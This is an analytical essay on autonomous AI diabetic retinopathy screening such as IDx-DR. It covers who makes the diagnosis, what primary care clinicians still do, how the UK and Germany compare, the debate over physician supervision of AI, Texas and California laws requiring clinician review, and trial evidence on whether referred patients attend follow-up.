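The remaining candidate is the family doctor or nurse practitioner who ordered the test:

1. A test result doesn't change a patient's care until someone responsible for the patient accepts it and acts on it.
2. The ordering clinician reviews the result and advises the patient to see a specialist or come back in a year.
3. A finding becomes a diagnosis when it enters the patient's care in this way.
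4. So the ordering clinician makes the diagnosis.

Most laboratory tests already work this way. A machine measures the sugar in a blood sample, and a doctor diagnoses diabetes. The IDx-DR label similarly calls for physicians to review results and advise patients about referral.

The argument for the software also gives too little weight to communication. *Failures of Diagnosis* uses "undiagnosis" for leaving a patient without a diagnosis, including when a practitioner works out what is wrong but doesn't tell the patient. A positive result left unread in an electronic record is about as useful for the woman's eyesight as no result.

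Yet that example also counts against the argument. If a practitioner can diagnose a patient and then fail to communicate the diagnosis, making a diagnosis is different from communicating it.

In another of Hogan and Ceusters' scenarios, Mr. Jones's daughter reads his doctor's note and writes to her brother, "Dad has type 2 diabetes mellitus". Her statement is true and she has good reason to believe it, but she hasn't diagnosed her father, because she trusted the doctor rather than reasoning from a clinical picture. A family doctor who cannot grade a retinal photograph but tells the patient what the software found is in much the same position. Abramoff similarly says, according to Robeznieks, that primary care doctors are essentially outsourcing the decision about the eye exam to the AI.

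The comparison with blood tests doesn't support the argument either, because a doctor has to interpret a blood sugar reading, whereas IDx-DR's result is already interpreted. *AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship* suggests that software that predicts disease could similarly reduce physicians to a "mediating" role, in which they learn the results, find the people at risk and discuss the options with them. This work is useful, and some of it takes skill, but the doctor doing it hasn't made the finding.

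The clinician does sometimes make a diagnosis. In another scenario, a second doctor reads the first doctor's diagnosis of Mr. Jones, adds his own findings and reaches a conclusion from both, which Hogan and Ceusters count as a new diagnosis. Similarly, if the woman's result is negative but she complains that straight lines have started to look bent, and her doctor suspects a problem in the macula and refers her anyway, the doctor has used the software's result as one piece of evidence among several. The argument that the ordering clinician makes the diagnosis is good in cases like this, where the clinician has information that the software lacks. In a routine visit by a patient without symptoms, the clinician may have nothing to add.

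### Why the answer depends on the result

The next step after screening depends on the result, a distinction missing from all three arguments. In an ordinary clinic, the 238 people (of 819) whom the software flagged in the IDx-DR trial would go on to a specialist, who could discover that 65 of them didn't have more than mild retinopathy. Of the 581 people the software cleared, 25 did have more than mild retinopathy. The researchers know this only because a reading center graded everyone's photographs. A clinic without a reading center would give those 25 people the same advice as the other 556, and the software's result could go unchecked until the next screening.

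The disease was unusually common in the trial. Suppose instead that a group of clinics screens 1,000 people, 10% of whom have the disease, and that the device performs at the trial's adjusted figures of 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. Leaving ungradable images aside, the results would be about as follows:

| | Has more than mild retinopathy | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 87 | 84 | 171 |
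| Cleared | 13 | 816 | 829 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

About half of the 171 positive results are correct. The 84 false alarms do limited harm to patients, because an eye doctor examines each patient before anyone considers treatment, but each one takes up an appointment. In 1957 the American writer M. S. Blumberg, whose work Schielen discusses, warned that false positives burden whoever does the follow-up and can discredit screening.

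A negative result from IDx-DR is correct far more often than a positive one. Only 13 of the 829 negative results are wrong, or about 1 in 64. Specialists check only the positive results, which is a sensible use of their time. This means that the software's result is final for 829 people, while a specialist makes the final diagnosis for the other 171, assuming they all attend.

Sorting the four meanings of diagnosis by result gives a clearer answer than any of the three arguments does alone:

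| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Who looked for signs | The software | The software |
| Who named the disease or ruled it out | The software, provisionally | The software |
| Who confirmed this by examination | The specialist | Nobody |
| Who decides what to do next | The specialist, based on the examination | The clinician, usually based on the software's result |
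| Whose finding is the final diagnosis | The specialist's | The software's, until the next test |

The lower right-hand entry calls a negative result a final diagnosis because, if a patient follows the advice to return in twelve months and sees no eye doctor in the meantime, there is no other finding about her retinas for that year. People are likely to resist this entry because it seems to give the software an authority that the FDA withheld when it insisted on the words "screening diagnosis only". But the FDA's wording describes what should happen after the test, and the patient may not have any further examination.

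In the British programs, trained graders without medical degrees have for years made the final decision that a photograph shows no disease, with colleagues checking a sample. IDx-DR differs in that nobody looks at the photographs.

### Later chances to catch a missed case

In the decision summary hosted by Innolitics, the FDA responds to the worry about missed cases by pointing to repeat screening and the yearly eye examination, where it expects "some percentage" of the wrongly cleared patients to be screened again. Sixty years earlier, Blumberg similarly thought a missed case would do less harm if screening would soon be repeated and the disease was neither infectious nor fast-moving.

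The yearly examination would catch the disease in roughly two to five of the 13 people wrongly cleared in the example. This assumes that half of them, six or seven, see an eye doctor within the year, which is about the share that Eydelman, the FDA official, gave for people with diabetes in general. In the studies cited in the trial's paper, ophthalmologists who looked into patients' eyes found between 33% and 73% of cases. The remaining eight to eleven people would have to wait for the next photographs.

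Even this may be too optimistic, since many of the people these devices serve skip eye examinations. Also, most cases the software misses are close to the threshold, where specialists probably miss more too. But a year's delay is less dangerous in these cases, except where there is macular edema, and this is the stronger part of the FDA's reply.

The reply depends on patients coming back, since someone who stays away for four years relies on one negative result for all that time. The label is rather vague about when they should return. It states that clinics should strongly encourage patients with negative results to test again "at an appropriate point in the future".

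The FDA has a reasonable argument that false negatives rarely do serious harm, but it doesn't show that someone else makes the diagnosis. If anything, the FDA is conceding that the software's finding stands until another test replaces it, and arguing that this is acceptable because the disease progresses slowly.

### Three harder cases

**The software gives no result.** Suppose the woman has a cataract and her photographs are too poor to use, even after drops. The software has assessed the quality of the photographs but not her retinas, so it hasn't diagnosed her, and neither has the ordering clinician. This is "undiagnosis" in the plainest sense, and it lasts until a specialist examines her.

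A busy clinic may treat an ungradable result as a negative one. In the trial, more than a quarter of the people whose images were too poor to grade had more than mild retinopathy. If the clinic sends such a patient home for a year, it has decided against further examination without any finding to support that decision. The ordering clinician's decision therefore matters most when the result is ungradable, even though the clinician cannot say what is wrong with the eye.

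An enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, can be visible in IDx-DR's photographs, but the software isn't designed to report it. Of the 11 people in the trial who had one, the software flagged five for retinopathy, so in a clinic they would have seen a specialist anyway. It cleared the other six. According to the trial report, an estimated one in about three people with an enlarged cup has some form of glaucoma. That would make two of the six, but the report cautions that these numbers are too small for a firm conclusion.

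They also defend leaving glaucoma out, writing that there is widespread evidence that finding retinopathy early is effective and worth the cost, but not yet for glaucoma. That's a reasonable basis for designing a screening test, though it is less comforting to a patient whose photograph shows the warning sign of glaucoma.

Nobody has diagnosed or misdiagnosed glaucoma in these six people. Hogan and Ceusters distinguish a misdiagnosis, which gets something wrong about the patient's disease, from a failure to diagnose a disease at all, which is what happened here. The software can therefore make the final diagnosis about retinopathy while nobody has made one about glaucoma. A patient who takes "negative" to mean that her eyes are healthy has reached a conclusion that neither the software nor her doctor reached. A human reader who noticed the cup might well have mentioned it, so this misunderstanding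 is more serious without one.

**The specialist disagrees with a positive result.** Suppose the software flags a woman, but the ophthalmologist who examines her sees only mild changes. Hanhart and colleagues discuss this situation and say that who should settle such disagreements has not been adequately resolved. In practice, the specialist usually does, because treatment and follow-up depend on what the specialist finds, so the final diagnosis in this case is mild retinopathy.

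When the specialist disagrees with the software, either may be wrong. The trial report suggests that in younger people the shiny inner surface of the retina can look like exudates, which would explain why the software had more false alarms in patients under 65. But ophthalmologists also miss a lot of retinopathy when their diagnoses are compared with a reading center's. Abramoff, who has a commercial interest in this explanation, says that they recognize healthy eyes and severe disease well but find mild and moderate disease hard to tell apart, because the difference can be a single hemorrhage.

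A careful specialist would check the original photographs before dismissing a positive result. Jones's second doctor could read what the first had written, but the device reports only that the result is positive. This makes checking harder than it needs to be, because the specialist can't tell which of the device's detectors responded or where.

The disagreement often matters less than it seems to. If there is no macular edema, the Academy's guidance for moderate retinopathy is more frequent follow-up, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the woman should come back in a year or sooner. A specialist who is unsure can choose the shorter interval with little downside. If the doubt is about macular edema, a cross-sectional scan can provide evidence missing from the flat photographs.

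Negative results that a specialist would have overruled must also be fairly common. For instance, a specialist might see hemorrhages outside the area that IDx-DR's photographs cover. But ordinary clinics rarely discover these cases, because they don't refer patients with negative results to a specialist.

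## What is left for the primary care clinician

A family doctor who starts using IDx-DR gives up very little of her work, because she probably never graded retinal photographs. The software replaces the eye doctor or remote grader who would have looked at the retina. The clinic still does the work before and after the grading, and it takes on some of the eye doctor's former work, such as telling the patient what the examination found.

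### The job, task by task

| Task | What the device does to it | What the clinician still does |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to test | Leaves it | Finds adults with diabetes who have no known retinopathy and no eye symptoms |
| Ordering | Changes it | Orders a test in the clinic instead of an outside examination |
| Reading the image | Takes it, mostly from eye doctors and graders | Nothing |
| Explaining the result | Changes it | Explains a finding that no colleague made |
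| Referring | Changes it, and can take over the paperwork | Advises the patient to go, and arranges the referral if the records system doesn't |
| Checking attendance | Leaves it, and creates more of it | Finds out whether the patient went |
| Treating the diabetes | Leaves it | Manages blood sugar, blood pressure and the rest |

The software analyzes only the photographs, so it can't tell when a patient shouldn't have been screened in the first place. Poschkamp and colleagues want anyone with sudden loss of vision, new flashes and floaters, or severe eye pain to skip routine screening and go straight to a specialist. A man might mention new floaters while a medical assistant is photographing his eyes for his overdue yearly test. The cause could be a tear near the edge of the retina, outside the area in the photographs. If the result was negative, he would go home for a year unless the assistant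 told the doctor about the floaters.

Explaining a positive result gets harder because the result has no grade, so the doctor can't tell the patient how bad the disease is. Where one patient in ten has the disease, about half of the positive results are wrong. If the doctor plays the result down, the patient may decide the appointment can wait, but playing it up will frighten many people who have nothing serious. The doctor also has to explain that a negative result covers only diabetic retinopathy, which is easy to leave out of a busy visit.

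Under the label, every patient with a positive result needs an immediate referral, but without a grade, an eye clinic with a long waiting list has less information for deciding whom to see first. The family doctor may know that one patient's vision has blurred and that another's blood sugar has been uncontrolled for years. If the referral is only an automatic alert, the eye clinic may never learn this.

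Primary care clinicians or diabetes specialists still handle all treatment of the diabetes itself. In the IDx-DR trial, for which people with high blood sugar were deliberately recruited, participants' HbA1c (a measure of blood sugar over about three months) averaged 9.4%, according to Innolitics. Many adults with diabetes aim for about 7%. These participants needed better control of their diabetes regardless of what their photographs showed, and a positive result gives the doctor another reason to press for it.

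### Reviewing a result that one cannot check

Under the IDx-DR label, physicians should "review IDx-DR results and advise patients of recommended referrals". Most family doctors can't tell whether a result is right, so it isn't obvious what the review is for.

One answer is that the question doesn't matter much, because primary care has lost nothing. Without the device, an American family doctor would have sent the patient to an eye doctor, or the photographs to a remote reading service, and accepted the report that came back. Accepting the software's report requires no more skill at interpreting the photographs.

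The opposing view is that a review by someone who can't check the result is only a formality, and may do harm by making everyone else feel safe. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) argues that requiring clinicians to approve AI outputs moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who are already short of time and attention. In its example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule with ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means extra documentation, and if the tool is right, the patient suffers a delay and the doctor may be liable.

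The endocrinologist in the example at least has an opinion about the nodule, but a family doctor usually has none about a retinal result, so the objection is stronger here. For the same reason, second-guessing the software would be a bad idea. In the earlier illustration of 1,000 people, the device flags 171 and clears 829, including 13 of the 100 who have the disease. If a doctor with no skill in reading retinas reversed one result in ten at random, missed cases would rise from 13 to about 20, and referrals to the eye clinic from 171 to about 237.

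A doctor's useful reasons to depart from the software's advice come from outside the photographs. The patient may have symptoms, or an old letter in the file may show that an eye doctor diagnosed retinopathy years ago and the patient should never have had this test. Staff may have filed an ungradable result as negative. A doctor can catch all of these in a minute without being able to interpret the photographs.

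The doctor's review is a formality when it comes to reading the images, but the rest of it is not. It would be more honest to describe the review as a check that the result fits the patient than as a safeguard against software errors. Protection against those errors has to come from testing the device beforehand and having experts regrade a sample of its work, as the researchers at Aravind did.

When an eye doctor examined the patient, that doctor was answerable for the finding, and the family doctor could phone and ask about it. Something may be lost with the device, because the family doctor may be the only clinician who ever deals with a patient whose result is negative. She doesn't interpret the images, but patients with questions about the result will come to her.

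### Who does these tasks elsewhere

These tasks don't have to be a primary care clinician's job, and in other countries many of them aren't. Poschkamp and colleagues' comparison of Britain and Germany shows that who does them depends heavily on the health system.

| | Who starts the test | Who reads the images | Where a positive result leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| US clinic with its own device | The clinician, usually during a visit for something else | Software | To an eye specialist, through the clinic |
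| UK diabetic eye screening | The program, which invites everyone eligible | Human graders, with software clearing some images in Scotland | To the hospital eye clinic, without going through the general practitioner |
| German ophthalmology practice | The patient, perhaps prompted by a diabetes doctor | The ophthalmologist, who examines the eye directly | Usually to further care in the same practice |
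| Retail screening | The customer, who often pays | Software, with a human grader in some services | To a general practitioner or ophthalmologist, if the service has arranged it |

Britain is the most instructive case because its National Health Service is otherwise strict about gatekeeping, the rule that patients reach specialists only through primary care. Patients generally need a referral to see a hospital ophthalmologist, except in emergencies. For most eye problems, the gatekeeper is an optometrist in a high-street shop. Many regions added a second check by an optometrist with advanced qualifications to reduce unnecessary hospital referrals for suspected glaucoma.

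Diabetic screening skips all of this. A grader's finding can be enough to send a patient straight to the hospital. Although the health service carefully limits access to specialists, it has evidently decided that a general practitioner's approval would add too little here to justify the delay. The program can omit that approval because it invites patients itself and has fixed the referral criteria in advance, but patients still need a general practitioner for their diabetes.

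A British program therefore does, as an organization, much of the work that IDx-DR's label leaves to an American physician. The American doctor has to remember that the patient is due, order the test, make the referral and follow up on the appointment, because no one else will. These jobs take persistence more than medical judgment, and a nurse or a well-designed records system could do most of them. Automatic alerts to an eye department already bring American clinics somewhat closer to the British arrangement, but the clinics still have no program that keeps track of every patient.

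In Germany, patients can go directly to an office-based ophthalmologist. National guidelines call for an examination every one or two years, depending on the patient's other risks, but patients and their diabetes doctors must make sure it happens. Poschkamp and colleagues describe AI and telemedicine as almost absent from routine diabetic eye care there. A screening device in a German family doctor's office would add a stop for patients who already see an ophthalmologist and would mainly help those who don't. The guidelines alone can't show how many patients that is.

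Retail screening gives primary care the least control. German opticians, who legally practice a craft and not a health profession, may run screening tests as long as they send anyone with a suspected abnormality to a physician for diagnosis. British shops may direct customers to their general practitioner. Either way, the doctor has to decide what to do about a result from a test that no clinician ordered, on a device the practice didn't choose. Poschkamp and colleagues warn that such services must not become "diagnostic dead ends". That is the main danger for the customer, but a service that avoids it by sending every doubtful result to a family doctor shifts the work to that doctor.

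### Heart risk from the same photographs

Retinal software can also send patients toward primary care. Yesil reported in *FDA Clears Retinal AI for Heart Disease* (November 30, 2026) that the FDA had cleared Mediwhale's Dr Noon CVD. The software uses retinal photographs to estimate a person's ten-year risk of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, the kind that causes most heart attacks and many strokes. According to Yesil, it is the first retinal imaging tool cleared in the United States for this purpose. It works with standard retinal cameras, and the patient doesn't have to fast or give blood.

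The family doctor refers a patient with a retinopathy result to someone who knows more about the problem, but for a heart-risk estimate she is usually the one with the relevant expertise. She decides whether to prescribe a statin or treat high blood pressure, and she can meaningfully review the estimate by measuring the patient's blood pressure and cholesterol and calculating the risk in the ordinary way.

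It also takes time. If the retinal estimate is high and the ordinary calculation is low, the doctor has to decide which to believe and explain the disagreement to a worried patient, probably after ordering the blood test that the photograph was supposed to make unnecessary. Yesil cautions that the clearance concerns accuracy and doesn't establish that patients do better in the long run. Six months earlier, Poschkamp and colleagues described similar services in British and German shops as exploratory, with limited evidence and open questions about who is professionally responsible.

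A clinic that already photographs its diabetic patients has the camera and the trained assistant, so it could find the second use tempting. The same photographs could then produce one result that sends a patient to an eye doctor and another that keeps her in the family doctor's care. Across primary care, this kind of software probably creates more work than retinopathy screening removes.

### What the doctors' organizations want

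The American Medical Association created the billing category for autonomous software but insists that physicians stay in charge. Robeznieks reports in *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* that Richard Frank, who helped write the classification, addressed this at the association's 2025 coding symposium. Frank said that autonomous devices would remain "under the judgment of the prudent physician" and that the classification doesn't imply that software is replacing physicians.

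The association and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework on the physician's role in August 2026. *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) quotes its central claim that physicians remain responsible for weighing the evidence and making decisions that suit each patient's circumstances and goals. John Whyte, the association's chief executive, went further in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, saying that physicians "have to be in the loop". But he also said he didn't think "simply performing a diagnostic test" is the practice of medicine.

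Whyte distinguishes between performing a test, which the device does, and practicing medicine with the result, which a physician does. This distinction would let the association accept IDx-DR without conceding anything. It works reasonably well for a positive result, which starts a series of decisions by people. It is less convincing for a negative result, because the doctor typically just adopts the software's finding and waits a year. It also fits poorly with the association's own billing manual, which calls the device autonomous precisely because it interprets the image.

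The American College of Physicians, which represents internists, many of them in primary care, takes the stricter position that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making" and shouldn't replace physicians' decisions. Whether IDx-DR is compatible with this depends on the decision in question. The software supports the internist's decision about whether to refer the patient, but it judges whether the retina is diseased without a physician's input. The college was writing about AI in general, and a rule that also covers chatbots and heart monitors probably can't settle the case of a yearly eye test.

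Poschkamp and colleagues, most of whom work in ophthalmology departments, support moving suitable tasks from ophthalmologists to trained staff, or to new roles such as managing the patient's route through the system. Their main condition is that someone plans that route and sets clear rules for when to escalate a case and what information goes with the patient. On that view, the family doctor's approval of each result matters less than whether a follow-up appointment is available.

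### The case against supervision

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a JAMA opinion article from August 2026, is the most direct attack on the medical organizations' position. In it, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI working alone is likely to provide better care than physicians, with or without AI, in taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

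The claim about supervision rests mainly on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments that combined people with AI, summarized in *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026). Working together improved the results when people were better at the task than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) gives an example in which the language model GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using it scored 76%.

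Emanuel and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts tend to distrust an algorithm's advice even when they know it is more accurate than they are, and doctors who lean on AI may lose the skill needed to correct it. Emanuel told Southwick that as AI improves, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to be wrong.

The argument is about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and most of its evidence comes from written cases and simulated patients. Retinal software does something much narrower. The argument also makes an exception for radiology, on the grounds that AI and a human work best together there because AI alone hasn't reliably beaten physicians. Reading retinal photographs is more like radiology than like taking a history, so one might expect the exception to apply.

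Whether supervision helps depends on who does it. The Stanford specialists were able to cut the software's false alarms because they could read the photographs. Judging by the 106 experiments, a family doctor who can't read them would probably make the results worse by overruling the software on what they show. The JAMA argument is therefore most persuasive for the kind of review that IDx-DR's label could be taken to ask for, and much less persuasive for review by a trained grader.

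Critics focused on the broader claim. Whyte objected that many of the studies were simulations, not blinded experiments, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the claim unproven for much the same reason. Emanuel concedes that few of the studies took place in real clinics, and says the lack of rules for regulation, liability and payment makes such studies hard to run.

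Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, points out in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that improving a measurable step in care doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. His example is a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI system improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce the rate of treatment failure. The same objection applies to retinal screening, because finding more retinopathy saves sight only if someone then treats the patient.

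Robert Wachter, who leads the department of medicine at the same university, accepts more of the argument than most critics do. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he agrees that AI will often beat doctors when it has well-organized facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But he thinks Emanuel and colleagues overlook the other things physicians do. He compares physicians with doormen, whom automatic doors were supposed to make redundant. Expensive apartment buildings still employ doormen because they also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints.

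Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied that, unlike keeping a doorman, keeping a doctor in charge of a task that AI does better could kill people. They also cited a study of 461 real patient visits in which an AI system interviewed patients online and recommended treatment. The physicians who then saw the patients had access to those recommendations but still recommended worse treatment than the AI. This is better evidence than a simulation, but the physicians may not have read the recommendations, so the study may show that doctors ignored the AI's advice more than that they made it worse.

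For retinopathy screening, both sides can be right. The device now decides which patients to refer to a specialist, which the family doctor never did anyway, and most of the tasks in the table above involve passing information along. Doing these tasks badly would harm patients, but the JAMA article doesn't suggest that doing them makes the software less accurate.

Neal Khosla and his father Vinod, who co-wrote the article, stand to gain if its prediction comes true. Neal runs Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI, and Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. In *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, the oncologist Vinay Prasad finds the central claim entirely plausible and notes that most essays in the journal come from people who profit from what they recommend. That is a fair point about double standards, but it doesn't make the evidence any stronger. Doctors' organizations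 also have an interest in the outcome.

### Laws that require a clinician's review

Texas has gone furthest toward requiring the review by law. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 1, 2025, a health care practitioner may use AI "for diagnostic purposes" if she acts within the scope of her license, no other law forbids the use, and she reviews "all records created with artificial intelligence" in a way that meets the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. She must also tell patients that she uses AI.

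The act does not define AI or exempt FDA-authorized devices. A family doctor who orders a retinal test from an autonomous device is almost certainly using AI for diagnostic purposes, so the act appears to cover these devices.

The software creates only the result, since an assistant takes the photographs with a camera. On a natural reading of the review requirement, the doctor complies by reading the result and handling it like any other test report, without looking at the retina.

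The bill as introduced in the Texas Legislature would have been much harder to satisfy, because it required practitioners to review all information from the AI "to ensure the accuracy" of it. A family doctor could hardly have done that for a retinal result without sending the photographs to an eye specialist, which would have defeated the purpose of the device. A House amendment replaced that duty with the present permission and its conditions. The change probably kept screening devices practical to use, whether or not legislators had them in mind.

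The primary care clinician still has a modest but useful duty to review the results. A clinic that lets negative results enter patients' records without anyone opening them seems to be breaking the law. The state can seek up to $5,000 for each negligent violation and $25,000 for each knowing one, and a regulator may discipline a clinic or practitioner after three violations of the same kind. These penalties give clinics a reason to do the check that a family doctor is able to do, including noticing when the software gave no result.

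A second Texas law, House Bill 149, requires a written disclosure when a patient "interacts with" an AI system as part of care, as Pierce (2025) explains in *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*. A woman who rests her chin on a camera while an assistant presses the button may or may not be interacting with AI, but the first law requires the clinic to tell her about it anyway, so a cautious clinic would do so in writing. Family doctors have to follow both laws, and *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use*, from the Texas Academy of Family Physicians (TAFP), explains the conditions to its members.

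California's new law, Assembly Bill 1979, is harder to apply to these devices. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Hunton's *California Law Extends CMIA Protections to Health Care Chatbots*, clinics must take reasonable steps to let licensed professionals use their own judgment whenever a "clinical decision support system" informs care. The definition includes any AI system whose classification or recommendation aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, so it easily covers AI retinal screening. A clinic could probably comply by leaving doctors free to refer patients despite a negative result.

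The same law also bars clinics from using AI to "independently perform" a clinical function that by law requires a license, which could be a serious problem for autonomous devices. If interpreting a retinal photograph for signs of disease is such a function, the law seems to forbid software from doing it with no clinician looking. If it is only a test, as Whyte's remark would suggest, and the practice of medicine begins when the doctor receives the result, the ban doesn't apply to the device. Concerned about this sort of uncertainty, hospitals, health plans and technology companies opposed the bill, complaining that its definition of AI could cover tools that are already regulated and widely used, according to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026).

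The bill's history favors the more permissive reading, though not decisively. The April 2026 version, summarized in the California Assembly's *AB 1979* (2026), would have required clinics to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on such a system's output. That requirement would have applied to the ordinary negative result, because the decision to wait a year usually has no other basis. A clinic might have had to add something such as a question about symptoms or an eye chart test, which would be good practice anyway. Legislators dropped the requirement. They also made an exception for software that books appointments, as Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains, so automatic scheduling after a positive result should be allowed if the scheduling itself needs no license. Until a licensing board or court rules on the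 point, a Californian clinic with one of these devices can't be sure which reading applies.

California has also left doctors unprotected when they disagree with software. On the day he signed that bill, Newsom vetoed another, AB 2575, which dealt with protection for clinicians who override clinical decision support (Azra Bihorac, *California kept clinical judgment in the law*, Nonalgorithmic, 2026). He praised the aim and urged the legislature to try again, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). The gap matters less for retinal screening than for the endocrinologist with the thyroid nodule. The most sensible override in screening is to refer a patient the software has cleared, and if the clinician is wrong, the usual result is an eye examination that the patient was supposed to have anyway.

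Other proposals would drop the review of individual cases. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for state legislators written by the American Legislative Exchange Council, has a category of "fully autonomous AI" that may diagnose, treat or triage without human supervision of each case. That description fits IDx-DR's reading of the retina better than anything in the Texas or California laws. Axios reported that Alon Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, who disagree about much else, proposed in May 2026 that autonomous clinical AI should need a license, as doctors do. For retinal devices, a license would shift the check to experts who can test the software before clinics rely on it. The family doctor would be left to decide whether the result makes sense for her patient.

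## Whether referred patients reach the specialist

A patient may never see an eye doctor even if a family doctor reviews the positive result, agrees with it and sends the referral the same day. In American studies of retinal screening software, between about a third and two thirds of referred patients had an eye examination during follow-up.

### From printed advice to a booked appointment

"Direct referral" can mean anything from printed advice to a booked appointment. Under IDx-DR's label, the patient may get only advice to see an eye care provider. Some programs automatically alert an eye department, but someone still has to contact the patient. Others book the appointment for the patient.

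Patients still have to travel to a booked appointment. Young people with diabetes and their families commonly report three barriers: confusion about whether they need the examination, the time an extra visit takes, and transportation (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*). An automatic alert keeps the referral from getting lost but doesn't remove these barriers.

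Results from glaucoma screening suggest that referral arrangements affect how many people see a specialist. *From Algorithm to Care* cites an Australian primary care study in which 37.5% of the people advised to seek further assessment reported going. In a program in Odisha, India, that did not use AI, 58% of people referred from community settings attended, compared with 96% of those referred within the base hospital. People already at a hospital are probably more willing to seek care, so distance may not explain the whole gap.

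The largest claimed benefit of booking comes from Poschkamp and colleagues, who write that diabetic screening programs that link results directly to a scheduled appointment have had up to five times the attendance of programs that only ask patients to make one. They cite *The Evolution of Teleophthalmology Programs in the United Kingdom* (Sim, Mitry and colleagues, 2016), a review of British remote eye care rather than a trial of autonomous screening. It was published two years before the FDA authorized IDx-DR.

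A fivefold rise is also possible only where attendance starts at 20% or less. A program that already gets 42% of its patients to the eye clinic can raise attendance at most 2.4-fold. In a randomized glaucoma trial in New York, also cited in *From Algorithm to Care*, patient navigation (staff helping patients get to their appointments) raised attendance from 38% to 52%. A clinic planning its own service will probably see a gain closer to this than to a fivefold rise.

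### The ACCESS trial

Wolf and colleagues ran the ACCESS trial at two sites of the Johns Hopkins pediatric diabetes center in Baltimore. They enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 who had diabetes, no known eye disease and no diabetic eye examination in the previous six months. They randomly assigned 81 to an IDx-DR examination during the visit. The other 83 got a referral to an eye care provider, a handout and a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered. IDx-DR is not authorized for anyone under 22, so a retina specialist also checked every image.

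All 81 people in the software group completed an examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group within six months. The researchers excluded one person who had joined another study. The software group's 100% rate is not very impressive, because the photographs themselves counted as the examination and the participants were already in the building. I find the low rate in the referral group more telling, because these families had received more encouragement than an ordinary clinic would offer.

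The software flagged 25 people, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye care provider within six months. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from 43% to 81%. Wolf and colleagues compare the 64% with 22% in the referral group and conclude that the software improved follow-through. But the flagged patients had been told that they had a disease, while the referral group had been told only that they were due for a check.

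Of the 81 people in the AI screening group, 16 saw an eye care provider after a positive result, compared with 18 of the 82 in the ordinary referral group. The numbers were similar, but none of the 18 had diabetic eye disease. Judging by the accuracy figures from the retina specialist's review, about 10 of the 25 people the software flagged had the disease and 15 were false alarms. The 16 who went therefore included between one and all ten of the real cases. The trial is decent evidence that the software directs visits toward people who are more likely to need them, but weaker evidence that it makes a given patient more likely to go.

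Some patients may not have understood or believed their result. In a survey after the examination, 66 of the 80 respondents in the software group (82.5%) agreed that their eyes were healthy. Only 56 people had a negative result, so at least 10 of the 25 who had just heard that they had diabetic eye disease must have agreed too. Given the number of false positives, several of them were probably right, but people who think their eyes are healthy have little reason to go to an eye appointment.

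One of the trial's authors is IDx's founder, Abramoff.

### Hearing the result at once

The RAIDERS trial in Rwanda tested whether patients are more likely to go to a referral clinic if they hear their result sooner. Software screened 823 adults with diabetes at four clinics in 2021 and flagged 275 of them. Staff told 136 of these patients right away, with a color-coded report. The other 139 heard by text message or phone three to five days later, after a person had graded their photographs. Within 30 days, 51.5% of the first group had gone to the referral clinic, compared with 39.6% of the second.

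Since the software had flagged everyone in both groups, this is a fairer comparison than the one in ACCESS. The difference is smaller, at 12 percentage points, and only just statistically significant. Nearly half of the patients who got their results immediately still didn't go to the specialist.

Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, combined these two trials with four non-randomized studies:

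| | What came with the software's result | Attended | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, ACCESS | Immediate result and scripted counseling | 64% in 6 months | 22%, advised to have a routine examination |
| US primary care, Liu and colleagues | A phone call within two weeks to schedule the visit | 55% in 12 months | 19%, earlier patients with a routine referral |
| Stanford, Dow and colleagues | Nothing further | 36% in 90 days | 12%, remote human grading |
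| Rwanda, RAIDERS | Immediate result and a color-coded report | 52% in 30 days | 40%, result after 3 to 5 days |
| China, Li and colleagues | A report with treatment advice | 78% in 2 weeks | 58%, human grading |
| Thailand, Chotcomwongse and colleagues | Text reminders before the appointment | 89%, period not specified | 71% or 77% (the review gives both), human grading |

Overall, patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend when software was part of the pathway, with a confidence interval from 1.18 to 3.03. Leigh and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low, partly because the results vary so much. Most of the programs also added something besides the software, such as a phone call or a reminder, which could have raised attendance by itself. The review points out that a human grader in the clinic could give an immediate result too.

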